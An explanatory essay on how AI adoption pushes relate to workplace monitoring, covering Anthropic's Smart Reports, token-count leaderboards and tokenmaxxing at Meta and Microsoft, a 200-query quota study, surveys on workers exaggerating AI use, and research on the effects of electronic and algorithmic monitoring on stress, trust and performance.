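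Employers often already have the data they would need to monitor workers. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) says that Anthropic's October 2026 report on its own workforce drew on personnel records, calendars, Slack threads, hiring scorecards and automatic logs of what its AI agents did, as well as interviews with 17 employees. Dominguez calls this a measurement method that any company can copy. Although Anthropic published a study that warns about surveillance, it also sells a tool that some people would call surveillance, which uses Claude to analyse a sample of employees' sessions with it. Customers on its Enterprise plan can produce up to ten of these "Smart Reports" a month at no extra charge, according to *Anthropic 推出 Claude 智慧報告 監控員工 AI 使用引發倫理爭議* (何, 2026).

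A company that can measure work cheaply may still not look at the results. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Managers' time is limited too, so a company can easily collect more scores than anyone has time to use. Monitoring also doesn't always require AI. The software that scored Salomons only needed to detect whether his mouse was moving.

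Employees vary widely in how much of this they know or suspect. The supervisor's team would have learned about the report the first time he asked someone about a slow hour. Heil's workshop participants had at least begun to wonder. Press coverage can also create suspicion without any change at an employee's own company. Wilkins (2026) covered Smart Reports for the technology site Futurism under the headline *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*. The tool is off until a company turns it on, and it hides users' names by default, according to InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026). Someone who sees only Wilkins's headline might feel watched at a company that has never used the tool.

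The dog walkers are evidence on the other side. People who keep quiet about saving ten hours a week must think there is a reasonable chance nobody will notice. They may have worried about monitoring, but not enough to give up their free time. Their employer was pleased enough with AI to want to know how much time it saved, but had to ask to find out.

The last step is nearly true by definition, because anyone who suspects monitoring already feels watched. Whether they mind is still an open question. Salomons had no objection to the time tracking, which recorded the hours the company was paying for, because he accepted that people would cheat if they reported their own. He objected to the productivity score, which came from the same software but could punish him for reading carefully.

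The customer-service scores that managers ignored are a harder case. A manager who knows the scores are unreliable may think the dashboard is harmless, but an employee may know only that an AI agent grades every conversation. She might avoid a joke that would have calmed an angry customer, in case the agent marks it as unprofessional. The company would then be paying for scores that made its service worse and taught its managers nothing. If she found out that managers ignored the scores, she would probably relax, though she might still wonder what would happen when the company bought a better model.

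The argument describes one way an AI push can make people feel watched. It is strongest when managers measure individuals, employees know they are being measured, and the results have consequences. The supervisor's team meets the first two conditions if he has used the report as he described, and his questions are arguably a consequence. The argument doesn't show that a push usually has this effect. A leader who likes close control might both push AI and monitor staff, and then dropping the push wouldn't end the monitoring.

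### The case for monitoring

Employers have to judge people's work, and managers' impressions are often unreliable. A manager may overrate someone who sits nearby or talks confidently in meetings, and may barely notice someone who works from home. The executives in Anthropic's study who valued more accurate feedback had good reason to. According to a 2025 opinion column in The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper, one attraction of using AI to measure workers is rewarding "performance" instead of "presence". The column calls the appeal of this approach superficial, and contrasts it with using AI to help teams organize themselves and to hand tasks down to frontline workers.

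Small samples can be unfair as well. Suppose a manager listens to five of the 800 calls that each employee takes in a month, and that every employee handles 5 percent of calls badly. About 23 percent of these equally good employees would have at least one bad call in their sample and hear about a mistake, while the rest would seem to have made none. A model that assessed all 800 calls correctly would find 40 bad ones for each employee.

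This advantage depends on how many errors the model makes and what kind. Random errors tend to even out over 800 calls. But if the model mistakes a particular accent for rudeness, it will give the same people lower scores every time, and scoring more calls will only make the result look more certain. A manager's prejudice does similar damage, although an employee may find it easier to challenge a person than a score.

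Records can protect employees too. Someone whose manager calls her slow can point to her records, if she is allowed to see them. Customers also have an interest in accurate documents and competent advice, which a company can't provide if it never checks its employees' work.

The supervisor's report covered errors as well as speed, so someone who worked slowly but made few mistakes could look good in it. Salomons had no such protection on timed tasks. He describes himself as an efficient computer user, but he had to rush because the system calculated his performance from the time he took and passed a task to someone else if he went over the limit. In his earlier corporate job, he had often told his staff to check their work two or three times.

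The report's weakness was its hourly detail. Some hours are slow because a batch of documents is difficult or because someone needed help. If 5 percent of hours look slow for these reasons, the supervisor of a team that works 96 hours a day would have about five slow hours to ask about every morning, or two a week for each member, even if everyone was working well. Weekly figures would be much more reliable. If the hours vary independently, averaging over a 40-hour week cuts the random variation to about a sixth of that for a single hour. The supervisor could still spot someone who was struggling, and he would rarely have to ask anyone about a single slow hour.

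## Measuring how much employees use AI

Using AI to measure someone's work is different from measuring how much that person uses AI. The supervisor who read a morning report on his 12-person team was measuring their work, whether or not they had used AI. A company that ranks its staff by how many questions they ask a chatbot is measuring AI use, so an employee who does excellent work without the chatbot will come last.

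An AI push gives leaders a reason to count AI use. If they have ordered every employee to use AI, they need figures for each person to know who has complied. These figures usually exist already because AI companies bill by the token. They are also available immediately, whereas an effect on sales or error rates may take months to show.

Companies have had better motives than enforcement. According to IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?*, they hoped that employees who experimented a lot would learn faster and find uses the whole company could adopt. Allwork.Space (2026), a site about the future of work, quotes the argument that most people won't try something new without an incentive.

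### What the usual metrics miss

| Usage metric | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logins or active users | People who opened the tool | What they did with it |
| Sessions or queries | Separate conversations or requests | Whether a request was hard, trivial or unrelated to work |
| Tokens | Text the model read and wrote | Whether anyone needed that text |
| Spending | The cost of that use | What the company got for its money |
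| Share of work assisted | Tasks in which AI played a part | How much AI contributed, and whether it helped |

Tokens are an especially poor guide to effort. An AI agent may reread its background material at every step of a task. If it has 50,000 tokens of background and takes 100 steps, it processes 5 million tokens, even if it produces only one page. An employee who gives the agent only the two documents it needs will use far fewer tokens and may get a better page.

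Some metrics come closer to measuring value. Anthropic gives business customers counts of messages and sessions, and also tells them how many of Claude's code edits programmers accepted or rejected. When an edit is accepted, someone has at least judged it good enough to keep. But a programmer who knows that her manager wants a high acceptance rate can simply accept more edits.

In an invented example, Dana and Luis both use AI to write property reports for an insurance company. In one month, Dana uses 12 million tokens and submits 60 reports, of which a reviewer accepts 36. Luis uses 3 million tokens and submits 50 reports, of which the reviewer accepts 45. Dana ranks first by tokens, even though Luis produces nine more reports that the company can use. The reviewer also spends time sending back 24 of Dana's reports and only five of Luis's. At $5 per million tokens, Dana's use costs $45 more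 than Luis's, which matters little compared with the extra accepted reports or the reviewer's time.

Ranking people by accepted reports would be fairer but could still mislead, because Dana may handle factories while Luis handles small flats. If the company set a target for accepted reports, both would have a reason to avoid the factories.

### Tokenmaxxing

Tokenmaxxing means using as many tokens as possible to look productive or enthusiastic about AI. The term appeared in Silicon Valley at the beginning of 2026, according to Tech.co's *What Is Tokenmaxxing and What Are the Dangers for Businesses?* People do it by writing very long prompts, keeping several agents running or choosing expensive models.

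At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by the tokens they used. Employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend". Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta's total had passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. If that was over the same 30 days, it averages more than 100,000 tokens a second, which nobody could reach by typing questions. Fortune estimated that this person's use could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees had left agents working for hours to raise their totals.

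Microsoft had a leaderboard too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter column for software engineers, reports that very senior engineers were in the leaderboard's top five and vice-presidents were in the top 20, although the vice-presidents often spent most of the day in meetings. Some of them may have rediscovered programming with the help of agents, but token counts don't show whether they had or were padding their usage. One Microsoft engineer admitted to tokenmaxxing to avoid being seen as using too few tokens, not to get on the leaderboard.

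Amazon told employees that their token use would not affect their performance reviews. Allwork.Space reports that several employees told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching it anyway, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools. These comments come from workers themselves, unlike the remarks on monitoring from Anthropic's study, and they directly connect the feeling of being watched with pressure to use AI. A few people at one company can't show how common the feeling is, but their comments do show that employees may not believe a company's promise to ignore a metric it still collects.

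The leaderboards failed even to encourage useful experiments. According to SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, they assumed that heavier use meant more innovation and productivity. That may have been roughly true before anyone ranked employees by their use, but a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Meta and Amazon scrapped the tracking after employees set bots to work on useless tasks, according to a July 2026 Fortune article citing the Financial Times. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

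DORA, a research programme on software development, lists other harms. Developers who want high totals may accept poor AI-written code without checking it properly, which leaves problems to fix later. Some reportedly keep their best prompts to themselves to beat their colleagues, much as Mark the paralegal did, so a leaderboard meant to spread good uses of AI can stop people from sharing them.

In July, Fortune reported that Uber had already spent its entire AI budget for 2026. Later that month, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) described companies whose costs were rising without a similar rise in productivity.

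Companies may still count employees' tokens after tokenmaxxing ends, because limiting an AI bill takes much the same data as pushing use up. Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* explains that long tasks done by agents have different cost patterns from ordinary chats, and the company offers customers spending caps and alerts. Employees who had worried about using too few tokens might start to worry within months about using too many.

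### A target of 200 queries a month

The company cases show that people game usage metrics, but not how much. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this at a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant. The requirement led many people who had never used the assistant to start. But employees' monthly totals clustered at the target, and 31 percent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

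An off-task query isn't necessarily fake, since someone may want a recipe for dinner. Better evidence of gaming came when the company cut the target to 100, because people who wanted recipes would have kept asking for them. Branches made the change at different times, so the economists could compare those that had switched with those that had not. The lower target reduced queries by 30 percent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the fall.

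Suppose employees had been sending 1,000 queries, 310 of them repeated or off-task. The lower target would remove 300 queries, about 270 of them repeated or off-task. That would leave about 40 such queries among the other 700, or roughly 6 percent. If the 31 percent figure still held just before the change, this suggests that employees sent most of the repeated or off-task queries only to meet the target.

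Sales employees' monthly sales rose by 7 percent after the change. Saved time can hardly explain all of that. Even sending 100 fewer one-minute queries a month would free less than two hours, or about 1 percent of a working month. Perhaps the higher target had also been distracting employees or reducing their goodwill, or perhaps the true effect on sales is smaller. The number of useful queries barely changed, so better uses of AI probably don't explain the increase.

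Gong and colleagues' study helps explain why employees might feel watched, although they did not set out to measure whether people felt that way. A monthly quota works only if the company counts each person's queries and employees know it. Gong and colleagues also write that firms increasingly track AI use and include it in performance evaluations, which gives employees more reason to care about the count.

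### How many workers fake it?

Hale (2026) reported in November, in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, that workers feel this pressure even when AI slows them down, and that they lie about how much it has helped them. Estimates of how many people do things like this vary widely, mostly because surveys ask about different behaviour.

The highest recent figure comes from a survey of 1,000 American workers that Visier, which sells software for analysing workforces, released at the end of September 2026. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48 percent of them admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, and 45 percent felt under pressure to use AI. Losing their job was the most common of the main concerns it lists, at 24 percent, followed by higher performance expectations, at 13 percent.

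Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators, asked workers the narrower question of whether they had told someone they used AI for a task they had done themselves. Only about 10 percent admitted they had, and 2 percent said they had done so many times. In an earlier survey by the recruitment company Howdy.com, 16 percent of respondents said they pretended to use AI, according to eWeek's *AI at Work*.

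These results are compatible. Someone who calls herself an expert after two training sessions is exaggerating and would count in Visier's 48 percent. But she wouldn't count in Omni Calculator's 10 percent, because she hasn't claimed that AI did a task she did herself. An employee who asks the company assistant the same question 40 times to meet a quota wouldn't count in the 10 percent either, because he did use AI. The 10 percent therefore probably understates how many people stage their AI use, while the 48 percent includes a lot of ordinary boasting.

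Some kinds of pretence seem to be declining. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, in surveys by the software company WalkMe, the share of American workers who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2 percent in 2025 to 28.3 percent in 2026. The 2026 survey covered 2,037 people. Some workers may have stopped pretending because they had learned to use AI, but learning wouldn't help someone who already knows how to use it and has a quota to meet.

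Andrea Derler, who leads research at Visier, said employees are more likely to exaggerate if their employer has ordered them to use AI, or if they feel the employer judges them on how they use it. This fits what happened at the medical-device company. On its own, the link in the survey would be weaker evidence, because companies may order AI use where staff have been reluctant, and reluctant staff may have more reason to exaggerate.

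A usage target makes little sense for some workers. A third of those in the Howdy.com survey said that learning, using and checking AI took as much time as their work had taken before. Others decide that a task doesn't need AI. In Omni Calculator's survey, 26 percent had avoided or refused AI for a task at least once without telling their manager or team, as had 40 percent of senior leaders, who were the heaviest users. People who know AI well may also know when not to use it, but a usage metric doesn't measure that judgment.

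Employees can exaggerate their use of AI and also hide the time it saves them. A worker could send pointless queries to meet a usage quota, use AI to finish a report in a third of the usual time, and not tell anyone about the time she saved. Her employer would see heavy use but no gain, and might wrongly conclude that the tool doesn't work.

### Anthropic's Smart Reports

Smart Reports, which Anthropic launched in autumn 2026, look at what employees use Claude for as well as how much it costs. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes the process:

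1. An Owner or Primary Owner, the most senior kinds of administrator on a company's Claude Enterprise account, turns the feature on. A separate setting lets viewers see individual users' names. Both are off by default.
2. An administrator, or someone else with the right permissions, chooses a team and a period of up to the last 28 days. They also choose which products to cover: ordinary chat, Claude Code for programming, or Claude Cowork. They can add their own questions.
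3. Claude reads a sample of the team's session transcripts. It groups them by type of work and type of output, such as analysis or code, and calculates what each group cost.
4. A few hours later, the viewer gets a set of interactive charts. Clicking on a type of work opens a list of sessions ranked by cost, each with its date, the product used and a one-paragraph summary.

The report's "Inefficiencies" section gives the number and cost of sessions that produced no useful result, and of sessions unrelated to work. The viewer can't open personal conversations or see who had them. Other sections list the most expensive sessions and the most common problems, such as output that didn't match the request, so a work session that went badly could still appear in the report with a summary.

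Claude also withholds summaries of sessions that it identifies as involving restricted topics, including health, religion, political views, union activity, harassment complaints and feelings about a named person. Viewers can't ask their own questions about these topics, and customers can't turn the restrictions off. But Anthropic promises to leave out individual sessions and names only for personal conversations, so it's unclear whether a session about joining a union could still appear in a list without its summary. The protection also depends on Claude recognizing the topic, and a request to "make this letter to my manager firmer" may not show whether the letter is a harassment complaint.

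If the company leaves the names setting off, the viewer sees "User" in place of the employee's name on every session. If the company turns it on, the viewer still sees "User" at first but can choose to reveal the name, and the system logs each reveal.

Anthropic tells customers to use the reports to understand how their company uses Claude and to plan spending on it, not to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions. A report can be useful if it shows, for example, that dozens of sessions failed because nobody had connected Claude to the customer database, which an administrator can fix in minutes. It might also show that five people keep writing the same instructions and could share one set.

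### Would the warning stop a manager?

Wilkins objects that managers can sort employees' AI work by cost and by what it produced, and so monitor how efficient each employee seems. He also doubts that the anonymity will hold, because ordinary AI models could easily identify people in an earlier dataset that Anthropic had anonymized. InternetUA raises a milder version of the first concern, saying that even if the reports aren't meant for assessing staff, they give managers another way to examine how people work.

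The objection about efficiency is strongest for employees who do most of their work in Claude. A list of their sessions with dates, costs and summaries is nearly a record of their working day, so a company that sets out to measure AI use may end up measuring their work as well.

In a small team, a manager may be able to identify people without seeing their names. If only one of four people handles payroll, a summary of a session about payroll errors identifies her. Anthropic advises customers to run reports on individual teams instead of the whole company because the results are more useful, but team reports also make people easier to recognize.

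A warning alone can't prevent any of this. Leaving names off is much more effective, because a viewer then has to work out who ran a session. A company might still have a good reason to turn names on, such as finding the person whose method everyone else should copy. Once names are on, the main obstacles to misuse are the log and the manager's own restraint. The log will deter a curious manager only if someone else reads it. And a manager who has seen that Dana spent $60 on a session that produced nothing may remember it at her next review without deciding to break the rule.

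Anthropic's warning is still useful as advice, because the reports are a bad way to judge a person. Claude reads only a sample of sessions, so an employee's best work may be missing. Some failed sessions are also worthwhile experiments. If employees expect a manager to hold every failure against them, they will stick to requests they know will work, and the company will learn less about what AI can do.

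Managers who want to rank people have easier ways to do it. Anthropic's ordinary usage analytics include member lists and figures for activity and spending. According to *Track your LLM Usage*, a page from Worklytics, which sells workplace analytics, customers can export each person's requests, tokens and spending for up to 90 days. Someone with both this data and a Smart Report could sometimes match an expensive session to the person who ran it, even with names turned off.

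InternetUA reports that Anthropic announced two less intrusive tools alongside Smart Reports. A shared budget lets a company limit a team's spending without ranking its members, and a staff survey lets it ask employees whether AI helps them. With a survey, nobody has to read employees' transcripts, but employees may exaggerate in their answers unless they trust the survey to be anonymous. Nearly half of the workers Visier questioned admitted exaggerating about AI to colleagues or leaders.

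## What other research says about monitoring at work

The supervisors and executives in Anthropic's interviews mostly had to guess how their staff felt about monitoring. Researchers have studied monitored employees directly since the 1980s, with far more people and often an unmonitored comparison group. Much of this work predates AI that can read every transcript, so it is a better guide to monitoring in general than to the newest tools.

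### Stress and trust

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. In this early version of the analysis, people under electronic monitoring reported more stress than people without it, with a correlation of 0.19. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction.

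A correlation of 0.11 is small. If an employer monitored half its staff, about 55 percent of the monitored workers would have above-average stress, compared with 45 percent of the others. But two out of three American workers experience electronic monitoring, according to California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026), so even a small effect would reach many people.

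The average also combines laboratory and field studies, which had different results. Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies, but a correlation of 0.16 in field studies. In one laboratory experiment they mention, students put wooden pegs in a box for only five minutes, so they had little to fear from a bad score.

Laboratory researchers can decide at random whom to monitor, whereas most field studies compare people whose employers had already decided whether to monitor them. Many field studies took place in call centres, where the work is highly standardized and may be stressful for other reasons. Monitoring may therefore not have caused all of the extra stress among monitored workers.

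The evidence on trust is thinner. Ravid and colleagues found that monitored people felt a greater invasion of privacy (a correlation of 0.34, from only four samples), but no clear difference in how fairly they thought their employer treated them. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, surveyed 435 European crowdworkers in three waves. They concluded that surveillance by algorithms undermines trust and perceived fairness, especially when it takes behaviour out of context. A report would take behaviour out of context if, for example, it showed a slow hour but not the broken scanner behind it.

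Most of these studies compare workers who are monitored with workers who are not. *People at Work 2025*, from the research arm of the payroll company ADP, covers the feeling of being watched. Workers who said they felt watched were more than three times more likely to report negative stress every day and almost four times more likely to report the lowest level of productivity.

Those gaps look much bigger than a correlation of 0.11 would suggest. One reason may be that stressed people are quicker to feel watched. An employee who already worries about losing her job may notice a dashboard that a calmer colleague ignores. Employers may also watch people more closely after their work slips. Like the interviews, ADP's figures link feeling watched with stress, but they can't show which came first.

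### Performance and rule-breaking

Employers often justify monitoring by its effect on performance, which seems close to zero on average. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 across 32 samples. Ravid and colleagues' early figures showed a correlation of 0.11 with how well people did their main tasks. But when they added other kinds of performance, such as learning, the correlation fell to 0.05, and the margin of error included zero.

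An average near zero can result from gains in some workplaces and losses in others, and field experiments have found both. In *Money or Monitoring*, Cai, Luo and Wang (2025) randomly varied how closely a Chinese car manufacturer monitored its new hires and the size of their signing bonuses. Closer monitoring improved the performance ratings managers gave, but it also made people more likely to quit. Bonuses led people to work longer hours and quit less often, without a significant gain in performance. The ratings are weaker evidence than a count of finished cars would be, since a manager who checks on someone more often may simply see more of their good work.

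Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, tested the opposite change, removing checklists from some of a company's stores. The benefits came entirely from stores where regional managers had predicted that removal would work. Staff did not seem to gain much production time, but their trust and commitment improved. Afterwards, the whole company dropped a checklist that people regarded as demeaning but kept another that helped to coordinate production.

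Managers may learn something useful from closer checks on a new hire at a car plant, who has no track record. People who already know their job may see a checklist mainly as a sign that head office doesn't trust them. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but it would account for both results.

Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, found that explaining the decision about monitoring mattered more than the monitoring itself. They hired people in an online labour market and sorted them by productivity. They randomly varied whether surveillance software ran and whether they justified that decision by the worker's performance. Surveillance had no significant effect on performance on average, but workers produced less when they got no explanation, even if the decision was to stop monitoring them. High performers didn't regard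 working without the software as a reward, according to UC San Diego, where Lyons works.

Employers also monitor people to stop them from breaking rules, but this may backfire. Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming told Brink News that his research had found "a strong correlation" between monitoring and employee deviance, which ranges from theft and sabotage to turning up late. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) call this effect paradoxical in *Stripped of agency*. They attribute it to monitored employees losing some of their sense of agency, the feeling that they are in charge of what they do. Someone who lets the software decide what counts as good behaviour may feel less responsible for anything it misses.

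Across 11 samples, Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between monitoring and rule-breaking. They list earlier work by Thiel among their sources, so their result isn't fully independent of his. Part of the correlation could also come from rule-breaking that leads to monitoring, since companies with a theft problem have more reason to install cameras. Even so, if monitoring reliably reduced rule-breaking, the correlation should be negative.

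### Does it matter whether a person or an algorithm watches?

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, ran four experiments comparing the two kinds of surveillance. In two of them, participants recruited at an American university brainstormed ideas for a theme park on a video call. Some believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed an AI was. The "AI" was a Zoom account the researchers had named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group got a message saying it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. Participants then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park.

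Among 157 students, those monitored by the supposed AI came up with 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by the assistant. When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 31 percent of the AI group criticized the monitoring, compared with 7 percent of the other group. But the assistant delivered the message in person and then left, while the AI account stayed in the call throughout.

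Schlund and Zitek therefore ran the experiment again with 117 people and made the two kinds of monitoring almost identical. The gap narrowed, with people under the AI thinking of 6.2 attractions on average and people under the assistant 7.7. About 12 percent criticized the AI, and nobody criticized the assistant. People under the AI also felt less autonomous, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling less autonomous seemed to explain why they criticized the monitoring more, but not why they had fewer ideas.

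Everyone in these experiments was monitored, so the results can't show whether monitoring itself made people less creative. Groups also got the scripted message no matter how hard they were working. One student fairly objected that it "wasn't that accurate" because they had been trying to write a lot. A real AI might have sent a more accurate message and annoyed people less.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) ran an experiment in which a real AI judged people's work. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30 percent for its photograph. About half the workers knew that ChatGPT would grade them, and the rest knew that a person would.

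| | Graded by a person | Graded by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a caption | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |

The workers graded by ChatGPT wrote more in less time. But after adjusting for length, their captions were worse by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how much grades usually vary). These workers were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, but that didn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with those tools tended to be better.

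So the students produced less when an AI judged them, while the caption writers produced more. Money may explain the difference, since the caption writers earned more if they impressed the grader, while the students got the same course credit however many attractions they invented. Most employees are probably closer to the caption writers, because their pay depends on satisfying whoever assesses them. Employers will also notice that AI grading costs less. ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67, while three graduate students needed an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

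*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments in which people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking by humans, because they worried less about being judged. Schlund and Zitek argue that the purpose of the tracking explains the different results. If tracking only gives you information about yourself, using a machine can spare you the embarrassment of someone else seeing it. If tracking helps decide your bonus, you may prefer a person, who can make allowances.

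They tested this by asking 814 people to imagine selling products by phone while either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. The table gives the average autonomy people expected to feel, on the seven-point scale.

| Purpose of the analysis | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate performance | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| To help the employee improve | 3.18 | 3.03 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people expected less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person. When the purpose was to help them improve, the difference was not statistically significant. Under the algorithm, changing the purpose from evaluation to improvement raised expected autonomy by 0.69 points, nearly twice the 0.36-point gap between the algorithm and a person when the purpose was evaluation. How an employer uses the scores may therefore matter more than whether a dashboard or a supervisor produces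 them.

People can dislike AI monitoring even when it is meant to keep them safe. Nikolova asked 2,172 Dutch adults to rate imaginary jobs that differed in who monitored workplace safety. They expected less satisfaction and less meaningful work under AI than under a human supervisor, and considered AI less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity. Adding a human supervisor to the AI didn't improve their ratings.

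Moritz and Pomrehn's *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower trust and perceived fairness. But the analysis includes the reactions of job applicants, who may object to being rejected by an algorithm without objecting to a dashboard at work.

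Studies that ask people to imagine a job may not show how they would react to AI monitoring in a real one. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) points out that people may dislike the idea of AI more than the experience of it, in which case imagined scenarios make AI monitoring look worse than it is. But such scenarios also rarely recreate the pressure of being watched in real time, which would make it look better than it is.

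### What softens the effect

Schlund and Zitek's telephone experiment suggests that monitoring bothers people less when its purpose is to help them. The meta-analyses offer little support for this. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave people feedback, compared with −0.02 when it didn't. The correlation with job satisfaction was also more negative with feedback, at −0.31 compared with −0.10.

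These results don't quite contradict each other, because feedback from a monitoring system may be a warning that you're falling behind, which doesn't help if you already know. Siegel and colleagues wanted to separately test monitoring meant for employees' development, but they found too few studies to do so for stress or satisfaction. When Ravid and colleagues compared monitored and unmonitored people, none of the studies they used on this kind of monitoring had measured stress. The evidence that feedback from monitoring helps therefore comes largely from people imagining a job in telephone sales.

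Monitoring seems to hurt job satisfaction more when workers have performance targets. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between monitoring and job satisfaction where people had a target to reach, compared with −0.08 where they had none. They found no clear difference for stress. An AI push that gives people a quota and counts their progress towards it combines monitoring with a target.

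Kala and Lyons' experiment is the best evidence that giving workers a reason for monitoring helps, because they randomly chose which workers got one. Ravid and colleagues also found no gain in performance when employers monitored people without an explicit purpose. Siegel and colleagues' estimates were too imprecise to show whether a stated purpose made any difference.

Employees' control over monitoring may help in a different way. Ravid and colleagues consider monitoring less invasive when employees have some control over it and when there are limits on who can see the data and how they can use it. They found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was less invasive and more open, but tended to find it stressful whatever form it took. An employer may therefore be able to make staff resent monitoring less without making it less stressful.

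### How leaders and employees see AI

Leaders who push AI may not know how their staff feel about it. In *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They’re Wrong*, first published in Harvard Business Review, Lovich, Meier and Taylor report on a survey by Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI. Leaders overestimated employees' enthusiasm for AI by more than a factor of two. Three-quarters of executives believed that their company was centred on its employees, but only 23 percent of staff who manage nobody agreed. The executives in Anthropic's interviews may also have been too optimistic about their staff.

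Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to executives, reports more positive attitudes. In its survey, 65 percent of employees said they were excited about using AI at work. Gartner also disputes that staff resistance explains disappointing results, and often blames executives who rush AI into use.

BCG's later survey, *AI at Work* (2026), covered 11,749 people in many countries. Among white-collar employees without managerial duties, only 33 percent said that leaders communicated clearly about AI, and 28 percent saw a strong match between what leaders said and what the organization did. Two-thirds of those who used AI regularly had little or no guidance on what to do with the time it saved. These findings support the earlier argument that employees have to guess what their employer wants.

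*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a working paper from the research network CESifo, gives the most detailed evidence on management. It uses surveys of more than 30,000 American employees by the polling company Gallup, where Makridis also works. Employees who thought their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Employees were more likely to see a clear strategy if their managers gave good feedback and they trusted their leaders. Makridis suggests that people judge the strategy more by how managers behave than by formal policy.

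The link between AI use and burnout also depended on whether employees saw a clear strategy. Among those who saw none, frequent users of AI reported 0.115 standard deviations more burnout than those who used it less, compared with about 0.04 among those who saw one. The gap narrowed more among people who had changed employers, from 0.27 to about 0.04.

Makridis also followed the same people over time and found that frequent users reported larger productivity gains where they trusted their leaders. This method helps rule out the explanation that cheerful people answer every question positively, but it doesn't rule out a change that affects several answers at once, such as the arrival of a better manager. Employees also estimated the gains themselves, and those who trust their leaders may be more inclined to believe that the tool their leaders chose works.

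These surveys measure different things:

| Survey results | Who collected the data | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| ADP Research | ADP, a payroll company | Feeling watched, stress and self-rated productivity |
| Lovich and colleagues | BCG, a consulting firm | Enthusiasm for AI and how leaders perceive it |
| Gartner | Gartner, a research and advisory firm | Excitement about using AI |
| *AI at Work* | BCG | AI use, guidance, enjoyment and trust in what leaders say |
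| Makridis | Gallup, a polling company | AI use, clarity of strategy, trust and burnout |

Only ADP's results deal with feeling watched. They concern monitoring in general and don't separate people whose leaders push AI from everyone else. The other results describe a broader unease that could have many causes. For example, a frequent AI user without a clear strategy may be burnt out because she fears someone is counting her prompts, or because nobody has told her which work to stop doing.

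### Is it the AI push or the monitoring?

To find out whether an AI push itself makes people feel watched, researchers would have to vary the push, keep the monitoring the same and ask people how they feel. None of the studies described here does all three, but two come close in different ways.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations, and offered the best of them the chance of more work at twice the pay. One group knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while another knew that the evaluator would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI. The second group switched to the AI's answer in 26.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent in the first group, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent.

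These freelancers knew the evaluator had instructions to judge them on their likely accuracy. They still gave up correct answers to avoid looking dependent on AI, apparently because they feared seeming unsure of their own judgement. Assuring them that the evaluator knew about their good track record didn't help. They had some reason to worry, because when Almog later asked returning freelancers to rate one another, the raters penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

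At Meta and the medical-device company, people inflated their AI use when others could see it. Almog's freelancers reacted differently, but both reactions make sense if workers show whatever they think the person looking will admire. A company with a leaderboard has made it clear that it admires heavy use, whereas Almog's freelancers had to guess. Visibility changed behaviour in both settings, but Almog didn't measure whether people felt watched, and nobody was pressing the freelancers to use more AI.

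The medical-device company instead changed the push, halving its query target but still counting each employee's queries. If Gong and colleagues had also asked employees before and after the cut whether they felt watched, the study would have been close to a direct test.

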